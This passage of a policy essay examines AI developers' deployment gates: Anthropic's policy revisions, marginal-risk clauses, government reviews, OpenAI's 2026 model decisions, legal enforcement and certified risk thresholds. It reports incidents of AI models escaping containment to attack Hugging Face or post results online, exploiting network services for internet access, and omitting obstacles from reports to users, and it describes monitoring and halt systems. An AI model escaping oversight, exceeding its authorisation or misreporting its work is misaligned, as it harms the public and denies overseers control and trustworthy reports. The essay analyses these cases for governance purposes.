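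That difficulty supports the case for revisable thresholds, but the threshold's definition also determines when other duties apply. An external review is compulsory only if the Trust requests one, or if a Risk Report covers a model above the threshold and its public version omits something important. So when Anthropic rewrites the definition, it also changes when outsiders must check its work. Anthropic's board approves these changes after consulting the Trust.

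### Uncertain measurements

Anthropic's first policy called for tests every three months and a sixfold safety buffer between a model and the next threshold, but the company later dropped both numbers. In a review after the first year, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer. Version 2.0 lengthened the interval to six months and replaced the buffer with informal forecasts. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise figure.

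It was probably right about the buffer. The numbers had still been useful, because they made small breaches visible. If a policy only requires tests "regularly", no one can show that a test was three days late.

The best evidence that the science is immature comes from biology. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. Passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either, since making a weapon takes more than answering questions. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are also available.

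A developer can have a gate despite this kind of uncertainty. Version 2.2 already required Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous in doubtful cases. Anthropic followed this rule in May 2025 when it activated ASL-3 for the relevant models, and it called the burden reasonable. The rule becomes a serious burden only when the next set of safeguards could stop the company's work.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced its finding that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of the company's two thresholds for AI research, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". As an extra precaution, it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

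Williams and Freund report another justification for the rewrite. Crossing a higher threshold could have triggered a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it. This is a serious flaw in a gate that a company judges for itself. The company can address it by weakening the consequence, as Anthropic did, or by letting somebody else make the judgment. If pausing had no downside, developers would respond to ambiguity with more caution, so the argument from immature science depends heavily on the argument about competitors.

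The case for discretion is stronger for safeguards. In version 2.2, Anthropic declined to set a pass mark for red-teaming because the right one depends on how well it monitors users and how quickly it repairs weaknesses. A filter that 2 percent of attackers defeat may protect the public better than one that 1 percent defeat, if the first is repaired within an hour and the second goes unrepaired for months. A universal limit on successful jailbreaks, of the kind SaferAI would accept, could therefore favour the less protective system.

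A developer could avoid this by setting a threshold for the whole system, such as the share of attackers who get dangerous help before anyone stops them. It could also publish a threshold for each model before testing begins. It could then change the threshold for the next model, but not for the current one after seeing its results.

### The cost of stopping alone

Anthropic's main argument in version 3 is that if one developer pauses to build safeguards while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to plan for.

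The argument depends on the pause being long enough for the company to lose its position. A short pause would not necessarily have that effect. OpenAI, for example, halted some of its training for two weeks in 2026 and then resumed. But some safeguards for the most capable models could take far longer. Anthropic cites RAND's assessment that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic's argument is strong against a promise to wait for this level of security, because the pause would have no foreseeable end.

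The argument against pausing alone also assumes that a pause would not change what other developers do. Williams and Freund think it might, because giving up revenue would be a credible signal of danger, while a Risk Report that admits high risk but defends deployment would attract much less attention. Anthropic would reply that ambiguous evidence makes a weak public case, however much revenue a developer gives up. No developer has tried a long pause on its own, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

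The third assumption is that the world is safer with the company at the frontier than without it. This may be true of Anthropic, but any developer could say the same about itself, and each profits from believing it. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic's reasoning should lead it to press harder for regulation. They also suggest unilateral promises that would burden it little, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability. The fear of falling behind does not explain why Anthropic left these out.

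### How marginal-risk clauses can lower the standard

A marginal-risk clause makes the concern about competitors part of the gate. Anthropic's clause was narrow at first. Williams and Freund recount that the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe.

By version 2.2, the clause applied to any competitor that had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that in that case "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It said that if it lowered its requirements, it would acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

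Version 3 no longer needs a clause for lowering the higher safeguards, because Anthropic no longer requires them of itself. When the risk from the whole industry is high, Anthropic can instead use a marginal risk analysis to justify going ahead, which it defines as arguing that its own risks are relatively lower given those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The Risk Report must then compare competitors' models and safeguards, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what Anthropic did to encourage regulation. If the analysis plays a major role, the board and the Trust must approve the report. Making the reasoning public under these conditions is better than leaving it in a footnote.

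However, a competitor's risk is unavoidable only from Anthropic's point of view. The competitor could avoid it, and may be making the same argument about Anthropic.

The earlier invented example, where each model's biological risk must stay below 1 in 10,000 per year, shows how this goes wrong. Suppose four developers have equally capable models, and one releases its model with safeguards so weak that the chance of an attack rises to 1 in 1,000. The other three correctly reason that any attacker can already use the poorly safeguarded model, so relaxing their own safeguards would add almost no risk, and all three relax them.

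A year later, the first developer repairs its safeguards. The attackers move to the other models, so the risk stays near 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. Each of the three developers can now argue that tightening its own safeguards would be pointless unless the other two do the same. Each step adds little risk, but together they make permanent a rise in risk that would have been temporary.

OpenAI's clause would slow this decline because it applies only after a competitor's release and requires OpenAI's safeguards to stay more protective than the competitor's. But a company can be slightly better than the worst in the industry and still far exceed its original risk limit. Anthropic's clause in version 2.2 could apply before the competitor had released anything, so two developers with such clauses could each have relaxed their safeguards because they expected the other to. Meta's "uniquely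 enable" threshold has a similar effect without a separate clause.

Version 3 also contains promises meant to raise standards, in an appendix that dates from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). In the current text, Anthropic promises to delay a model above its AI research threshold in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

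In the second situation, the promise therefore no longer applies if even one competitor is careless, and a single careful competitor is not enough to oblige Anthropic to wait. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to its own judgment.

### Legal exposure

California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, and the attorney general can enforce a precise promise more easily than a vague one. Some of Anthropic's choices are consistent with wanting to limit this legal exposure. It handles its statutory duties in separate documents and uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense rather than the legal one. It also released version 3.0, which includes explicitly nonbinding goals, less than two months after the law took effect.

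These facts also have ordinary explanations. Separate documents let a company comply with different laws without rewriting its main policy. Version 3.4 also contains many promises that are easy to check, including deadlines and the figure of 200 employees. A company mainly afraid of liability would probably have made those vague too. SB 53's penalties are also small for a company of this size. The legal motive is plausible, but the public evidence does not establish it.

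Whatever Anthropic's motives, a law that enforces the commitments a company chooses to write gives companies an incentive to keep them vague. Legislators can remove this incentive by requiring every developer to state a threshold, as the European code of practice does for capability tiers.

### Broad access as a source of security

Tang Jie acted on his view by releasing Zhipu's latest model openly, according to TechCentral. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staff member, gives a fuller argument for wide release, though not specifically for publishing model weights. He argues that society gets the defensive benefits of AI only if many people can use it, and that developers improve their safeguards by watching people use a model at scale. He also fears that restricted access would concentrate the technology among already powerful governments and companies.

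This argument is strongest for abilities that help defenders as much as attackers. A model that finds flaws in software can help the owner repair them before attackers exploit them. In version 2.2, Anthropic left the threshold for cyber operations open partly because the same abilities might serve defence. For weapons that can kill many people, Anthropic saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities".

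Open release also removes the chance to correct a mistake, because nobody can recall weights once people have copied them. Anthropic noted that a model with public weights might be unable to pass Anthropic's red-teaming tests, since users can strip out the safeguards. The gate for such a model has to be the decision whether to publish the weights. A developer that favours openness could still name the capability at which it would keep the weights private. Tang's argument is a reason to set that level high, but it does not justify leaving it unstated.

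### Secret tests and Executive Order 14409

Developers have a good reason to keep some details of their tests secret. A complete list of the weapons-related tasks that worry Anthropic would help an attacker. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic published the general threshold but kept the list of specific capabilities confidential, planning to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason. Version 3.4 allows redactions to protect intellectual property. A rival might learn something from a description of training methods, but it would learn little from the level of danger at which Anthropic stops.

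Governments can be even more secretive than developers. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a process for reviewing AI models. Developers would give the government access to a model for up to thirty days before release. Participation is formally voluntary, and the benchmarking is classified. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that by August the White House had decided to keep the whole framework secret.

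Two releases that summer showed how a gate without public criteria works. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both under export controls. According to TechCentral, Amazon researchers had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says they had simply asked the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The model identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide overnight. TechCentral reports that access returned after two weeks, while De Mooy puts the shutdown at nineteen days.

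Anthropic made a marginal-risk argument, objecting that less capable models from its rivals could do the same thing. Without a published threshold, outsiders could not tell whether that comparison was relevant. Anthropic said the negotiation had followed no rules or protocol.

OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies, apparently at the government's request. De Mooy describes a two-week restricted rollout and a list of roughly 100 organisations with access, for which the government had published no selection criteria. Hyperdimensional argued at the time that even the administration did not know what a model had to satisfy, so it would refuse every request for a general release. That prediction was too strong, since the restrictions on both companies' models ended within weeks. But other developers could not tell from this what they would have to show.

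De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review such models before release and that some technical details should stay classified. She proposes separating the threshold from the test, as export controls have done for decades. The US government published the encryption key lengths and hardware performance levels that brought a product under its rules, and kept its assessment methods classified. A company could work out its obligations without learning how the government judged the product. For AI, officials could publish the capabilities or the amount of training compute that trigger a review and keep their red-teaming benchmarks secret.

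The comparison fits training compute better than capability. An engineer can read a key length from a product's specification, but somebody has to test a model to find out whether it can automate a cyberattack. Compute is easy to count in advance, so De Mooy would use it, but only as a first screen. Developers can stay just under a limit, get more from the same compute as methods improve, or add dangerous abilities through cheap later training.

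With a public trigger, a developer also knows only that a review will happen, not what result would pass. De Mooy would therefore require a written decision based on published standards, a fixed set of possible outcomes, and release by default when time runs out. The benchmark could stay classified under these rules, as long as someone outside the agency has clearance to check that it measures what the published threshold describes.

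## What outsiders can ask once a gate is public

Once a gate is published, outsiders can ask whether the developer ran the test it promised and whether the required safeguard was working on the day of release. A journalist or legislator can compare the answers with the published rule without knowing how to test a model for biological risks. These questions are narrower than whether the model is safe, which outsiders cannot establish and a developer's own staff may disagree about.

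This is the main argument for public gates, and it holds even when the threshold is poor, because critics can point that out and propose a better one. They can also see when the developer changes the threshold. Stelling and colleagues make this point about explicit limits on acceptable risk, and add that one company's specific promise is evidence against a competitor's claim that such promises are impractical. Outsiders can also see small lapses, such as Anthropic's late round of tests.

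### Ten questions and what would answer them

De Mooy listed five questions about the US government's secret reviews of AI models and proposed testing whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer them. A similar list for a developer's gate has about ten questions.

| Question | An answer that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Which models and uses does the rule cover? | A definition that lets an outsider tell, before release, whether a given model falls under the rule |
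| What result triggers the gate? | A named test with a score, or an observable ability, fixed before testing begins |
| Who tested the model, and with what access? | The testers' names, how long they had, and whether they could use a version that hardly ever refuses |
| What safeguards did the rule require, and how did the developer test them? | The required level of protection next to the measured one |
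| Who decided, and who could have said no? | A named person or body, the advice they received, and anyone with a veto |
| What exceptions exist? | A complete list, with a duty to announce each use |
| Does the rule cover internal use? | The conditions staff must meet before they run the model on company systems |
| What happens after release? | The findings that would make the developer restrict or withdraw the model, and how quickly |
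| What changed since the last version, and why? | A log that gives a reason for each change and says whether it loosens the rule |
| Did the developer follow the rule? | A dated record that somebody outside the company has checked |

A satisfactory answer can be short, but it has to include both the result and the standard it is measured against. If a developer reports that its safeguards stopped 97 percent of simulated attackers, readers also need to know what percentage its framework required.

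Developers have also explained their changes poorly. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that weakened a promise without a clear justification. They argue that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat from the promise unless the developer logs and explains its changes.

### Who can use the answers

Regulators can use the answers to check whether a framework meets the law and to find gaps that need new rules. Investors can judge how exposed a developer is to a lawsuit or a forced withdrawal. Business customers have a similar interest, since they may inherit some of the risk of a model they build on. De Mooy recounts that when export controls led Anthropic to shut down its newest models in the summer of 2026, customers learned without warning that a government decision could cut off a critical supplier. A bank or hospital that knows which findings would make a developer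 withdraw a model can arrange a substitute in advance.

Insurers have few past AI disasters from which to calculate a premium, so they depend heavily on what they can learn about a developer's precautions. They could make a policy conditional on the developer keeping its published safeguards. Employees can compare the published rule with what they see at work, and a regulator can do more with their report of a skipped test than with a general worry about safety.

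After an accident, courts can use the answers to decide whether the developer was negligent. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly expects outside audits of developers' risk controls to help courts distinguish reckless or negligent conduct from a true accident or a gap in the best practice of the time.

### OpenAI's decisions from August to November 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI released one model at its highest danger level, withheld the next, released a third, and publicly explained each decision.

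Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI determined on 7 August that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Later that month, many Astra workloads were still on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure computing environments. OpenAI also extended its monitoring rules to all uses of Astra that involved tools. Under these rules, automated classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this increased the computing needed for the monitored activity by 20 percent. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later with restricted cyber features.

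In late September, OpenAI withheld the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company's reason was that the model was not as good as OpenAI wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. It rated both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). In an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its own choosing in 53.5 percent of attempts, against 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore tightened the default limits on risky requests, acknowledging that this would hinder some legitimate security research and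 make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

The next day, OpenAI published its account of how it manages risk from training to deployment. A model has to pass a safety review before it advances to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

The table applies the ten questions to these decisions.

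| Question | Is the answer public? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models and uses covered | Partly | The framework lists the dangerous abilities it covers, but none of them matches the reason for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Trigger | Partly | OpenAI defines Critical in words, but it has given no level for staying within instructions |
| Testers and access | Partly | OpenAI names outside testers for the released models; the stated reason for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra is its own assessment |
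| Safeguards | Partly | OpenAI describes the safeguards, but it had set no Critical standard in advance |
| Who decided | Partly | The procedure is public, but the advice and any disagreement behind each decision are not |
| Exceptions | Yes | OpenAI may relax its requirements after a competitor's unsafe release, and must announce it |
| Internal use | Partly | OpenAI describes its controls, but California disputes how well they worked |
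| After release | Mostly no | OpenAI can reassess a model, but its framework names no finding that would force a withdrawal |
| Changes | Partly | OpenAI explained why it was rewriting its framework while the new text was still in progress |
| Whether OpenAI followed the rule | No | No outsider has publicly checked all the steps |

The most serious gap for GPT-6 Astra is that outsiders cannot compare its safeguards with a requirement set beforehand. The Preparedness Framework had left the Critical standard undefined, and OpenAI chose the safeguards while deciding whether to release the model. Outsiders can confirm that the company paused work, announced the rating and restricted the model. OpenAI could not reasonably have been expected to list all of Astra's safeguards in 2025, but it could have said how much protection they had to provide, for example by setting the largest share of attackers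 they could let through.

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it formally rated Astra Critical. The strictest controls already applied to Astra by then, which suggests that the company considered the rating likely. It is unclear whether the halt in development that the framework requires at the Critical level ever formally took effect, or whether it would have applied to that run.

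### Why GPT-6.1 Astra failed and GPT-6.2 Astra passed

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra was cautious, but it's hard to connect to the written gate. None of the framework's three Tracked Categories covers following instructions, and the framework sets no standard for how reliably a model must do so before release. The company appears to have used its own judgment to go beyond the published rule.

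The release of GPT-6.2 Astra shows why a written standard would help. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's findings that the two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Poor reporting to users was one of the two reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. That model may have been much worse at reporting than GPT-6.2 Astra, which may also have become much better at staying within its instructions. Without a published pass mark, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met a standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed or OpenAI accepted a weakness it had rejected two months earlier.

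OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the weakness in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has a page on it titled "Blocker Deception" and a log of changes to the card. OpenAI also disclosed that the new models were worse at resisting jailbreaks in early tests, which led it to adjust what they refuse. It reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests, too. thezvi argues that similar scores may hide a decline, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. The scores alone can't settle this, so outsiders should also ask how the testers tried to make the tests realistic.

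### Internal use

A gate that applies only to public release would not have covered the main incidents of July 2026. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes two cases, both involving internal models the public never had. In one, models from which OpenAI had removed the usual restrictions attacked Hugging Face. In the other, a model ignored instructions to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to a new aeroplane falling on bystanders during a test flight.

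OpenAI now publishes some information about internal use, though the amount varies. According to its contents list, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has less than a page on internal deployment and about 28 pages on whether people can monitor the model. The monitoring chapter includes an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

According to the November post, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI no longer connects the environments where it trains frontier models to the live internet. Once a model is in internal use, staff may give it access to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and live monitoring. A system called Control Room can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, a figure an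 auditor could check by timing a halt.

IT之家 also reports a failure on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a badly configured network service to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days. Outsiders can ask, for example, whether the monitors detected the incident in time and what OpenAI had to show before it resumed.

### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

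The four outside groups that OpenAI engaged on 16 November are only a partial answer to the last of the ten questions. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo Research will have a team of six inside the company for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

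These studies are useful, and Apollo's terms partly protect its independence. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material but cannot object to a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. But three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the arrangement made it easy for the company to hide what it wanted. They regard it as a retreat from the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. The researchers are in a dispute with the company, but the published terms support their claim about access, since the assessors cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages and may speak only to certain staff.

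A follow-up study by Transluce, planned for early 2027, would come closest to testing the gate. It is meant to cover how test results influence decisions to release a model.

### Grok 4

OpenAI published some evidence, so its critics can dispute it. Stelling and colleagues cite the case of Grok 4, which xAI released without a model card despite having promised to share evaluation results. Outsiders therefore had no card from which to learn what the tests had found or how well the safeguards had worked.

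The missing card shows that xAI did not keep its promise to report, but not that it skipped the tests or that Grok 4 was dangerous. Critics could point to the broken promise only because xAI had made it in public. A developer that had promised nothing could have released the same model the same way without breaking a commitment.

### When developers ignore or rewrite their rules

One objection is that a public gate restrains a developer only as long as the developer wants it to, because the developer writes the rule, interprets it and can replace it when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic removed its general commitment to pause after finding the higher safeguards hard to meet. The Free Press Journal reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds.

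OpenAI described the changes as a tightening of standards, with stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards. That may prove correct, and a company should be able to fix a rule that experience has shown to be faulty. Even so, the objection is correct that publishing a gate does not by itself stop a company from weakening it. Publication makes the weakening visible, and the consequences depend on whether customers, staff or the authorities respond.

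A developer could make its gate harder to evade by announcing any looser version some months before it takes effect. Outsiders could then object while there was still time to affect a release.

### What companies disclosed about their White House commitments

Promises that companies made to the US government in 2023 give some evidence of what happens when nobody has to report on them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined sixteen companies that had signed eight voluntary commitments on topics such as red-teaming, model weight security and public reporting.

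The commitments included no criteria for judging whether a company had kept them, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The three on weight security, for example, were cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company scored 1 if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. The researchers searched by hand and with an AI search tool for documents published up to the end of 2024, and scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator.

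The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60 percent. Weight security had the lowest average, at 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero on it.

These figures measure disclosure. A score of 0 can mean that a company did nothing, or that it acted but published no evidence. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and security teams have good reasons to keep some defences private. Wang and colleagues acknowledge all this, but think that most companies could reveal more without harming themselves. Some of the companies that scored 0 on weight security mostly do not develop models, so that commitment suited them poorly.

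The study's most useful finding for deployment gates is how little the public could learn about promises made at the White House. Even the models covered depended on when a company signed. Companies that signed in July 2023 made promises about models more powerful than any then available, while those that signed in September made promises about models more powerful than their own best model. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, fitted to what each company does, and a public report six months after signing. The scores are almost two years old, and California's law now requires large developers to publish their frameworks. But outsiders also need a record of what each company did, because a framework only describes what it intends to do.

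### How consumer-protection law reaches a broken promise

In the United States, a company that breaks a public promise may be guilty of deception even if no law required the promise. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and if it is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not need an AI-specific law to apply this test to a safety framework.

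A simple case would be a developer that promises outside testing before every release, skips it for one model and leaves the promise on its website. The FTC would still have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which would be easier if they were banks that chose the model partly for its safeguards than if they were people using it for personal messages. The developer would have a good defence if it had openly changed the rule before the release. Deception law is therefore much more effective when a developer quietly breaks a promise than when it first announces a change. Like SB 53, it also does little about promises to make risk "acceptable".

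The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It normally seeks an order against the practice, and can seek penalties if the company violates the order. A settlement that includes such an order could therefore expose a company to fines for breaking a commitment it first made voluntarily.

In September 2026, the White House and leading developers announced a voluntary agreement under which the developers promised internal controls and outside audits. The Cato Institute sees it as a strength that these promises are public, because the FTC might be able to act if a developer breaks them. The FTC would not have this basis for acting against a developer that never signed. Cato also warns that the agreement does not specify who decides whether a company's controls are "robust", whether a good audit protects the company from prosecution, or which penalties the government may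 use.

On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*). The inquiry does not mean the FTC has found that any of them deceived the public.

California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test models under strict control and constant oversight, and that the company broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state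 wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack.

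OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court. The claim about misleading statements depends on what OpenAI told the public, so a developer could reduce that risk by saying less, but this would not protect it from the nuisance claim, which depends on the danger itself. The attorney general complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. If the case goes ahead, the court can order the company to hand over internal records, including those that would show whether it followed its own policies.

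## What a certified risk threshold would state

Under certification against a risk threshold, an authority would set the maximum acceptable risk, and an independent body would certify that a model stays below it. OpenAI has never stated such a maximum. A court that obtained all of OpenAI's internal records could therefore check whether the company had followed its own policies, but not whether a model was too dangerous to release.

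The case for a numerical limit starts from the fact that developers accept some risk with every release. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer without a stated limit still sets one through its choice of safeguards, and most outsiders cannot work out what it is. When one developer wrote that the science of AI risk assessment was still developing, Stelling and colleagues agreed but replied that the company would be operating with some risk tolerance in the meantime and should state it.

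A numerical limit also allows comparisons between risks. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that a limit in expected deaths or dollars can apply equally to cyberattacks and biological weapons. A developer that sets a separate capability threshold for each danger may unknowingly accept far more risk from one than from another. Koessler and colleagues concede that estimating the risks would be enough to correct this, but also setting the limit in advance makes it harder for the developer to declare an estimate acceptable after seeing it.

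A fixed limit would also resist the gradual weakening that marginal-risk clauses allow, which Ziosi and colleagues compare to slowly boiling a frog. A limit of 1 in 10,000 per year would not change because a competitor released a model carelessly.

Insurers could use the number too. If an attack would cost $100 billion, a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year means an average loss of $10 million per year. An insurer could use that figure as a starting point for the premium. It would charge more than that because it needs reserves to cover the full loss if an attack happens.

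### The full claim

A certificate that put the risk "below 1 in 10,000" and stopped there would be almost useless. The complete claim is longer:

*For this model, with these safeguards and this access, the probability of harm of at least severity X within period T is at most p, held with confidence c, on this evidence, until this date or change.*

The table fills in each part with an invented example.

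| Part | Invented example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version 3 of a named model | The developer can apply the certificate to a later, more capable version |
| Safeguards | The filters, monitoring and account bans in use on the test date | The developer can weaken them and keep the certificate |
| Access | Registered customers, through the developer's own servers | Nobody can estimate how many attackers will reach the model |
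| Severity X | A biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people | Readers cannot tell a minor fraud from an epidemic |
| Period T | Twelve months | Readers cannot tell 1 in 10,000 per year from 1 in 10,000 per day, which is about 1 in 28 per year |
| Probability p | 1 in 10,000 | Readers know what could happen but not how likely it is |
| Confidence c | 95 percent | A guess looks as solid as a well-tested estimate |
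| Evidence | Test reports, data on attacks and expert estimates | Nobody can repeat or dispute the assessment |
| Expiry | One year, or any change to the model, safeguards or access | The certificate outlives the conditions that made it true |

The probability p, which is how often the harm would happen, is easy to confuse with the confidence c, which is how sure the certifier is that the true risk is no higher than p. Suppose a certifier is 95 percent sure that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, but sees a 5 percent chance that it has badly misjudged the safeguards and the risk is 1 in 100. That 5 percent chance alone contributes a risk of 5 in 10,000, which is five times the limit. The certifier therefore needs either much higher confidence or a bound on how high the risk could be if its estimate is wrong.

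A risk threshold needs more than one level of severity if the worst cases matter most, because an attack that kills 1,000 people and one that kills ten million both count as "at least 1,000". Koessler and colleagues find that regulators who limit deaths usually set several severity levels, with lower maximum probabilities for larger disasters. A certificate for an AI model could likewise set a maximum probability of 1 in 10,000 for a thousand deaths and 1 in a million for a hundred thousand.

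Koessler and colleagues suggest that a risk threshold might cover twelve months, to suit the yearly business cycle, but point out that a biological weapon can take several years to develop. A twelve-month limit would exclude an attack carried out three years after the model helped the attacker. A better certificate would count every attack that relied on help given during the year, whenever the attack took place.

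Someone also has to define which harms count as caused by the model. Under the "but-for" test that lawyers use, a harm counts if it would not have occurred without the model. Koessler and colleagues think this may include too many harms, and suggest a rule limited to direct effects. This rule would cover an attacker's victims but leave out workers who lose their jobs to AI.

For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, a certified threshold would normally limit the increase in risk that the model causes. The increase has to be stated as an absolute amount, because 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 percent more deaths from shark attacks. It also has to be measured from a fixed baseline. If the baseline included competitors' expected models, the limit would have the same weakness as a marginal-risk clause.

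### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, and the calculation works like the one in the first section. Suppose that people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to use a model for a biological attack, counting each attacker's whole effort as one attempt. The safeguards fail in 1 attempt out of 10,000, and 1 assisted attempt in 1,000 ends in a catastrophe that kills at least a thousand people. The annual risk is then about

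1,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000

On average, one attacker gets past the safeguards every ten years, and one such attacker in a thousand succeeds. The calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they would not be if attackers shared a working jailbreak.

This model would only just meet a limit of 1 in 10,000. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the European code of practice requires a safety margin when developers decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for a model that improves after testing, tests that missed some of its abilities, and safeguards that users get around. If the certifier wanted a tenfold margin, the safeguards could fail in at most 1 in 100,000 attempts.

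The example also shows why the claim should specify access to the model. If the developer made the model free and attempts rose to 10,000 a year, the risk would rise to 1 in 1,000 even if the model and its safeguards stayed the same. If thieves instead published the weights and attackers removed the safeguards, all 1,000 attempts would get the model's help, and the expected number of catastrophes would be one a year. Even a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of such a theft would add several times the permitted risk. The certifier would therefore have to examine the developer's information security as well as its filters.

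A certificate for a capability test score would leave most of this out. It might state that the model answers fewer than 40 percent of the questions on a virology test. In the worked example, capability affects only the last factor, the share of assisted attempts that end in catastrophe. If the developer cut the number of attempts from 1,000 to 100 by vetting its customers, the risk would fall to 1 in 100,000, but the test score would stay the same.

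Koessler and colleagues list influences on risk that a capability test misses, including how willing and able attackers are and how well society has prepared. They also found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause a disaster and gave little thought to how likely that was. A threshold set this way can be too strict, for example when attackers cannot get access to the model.

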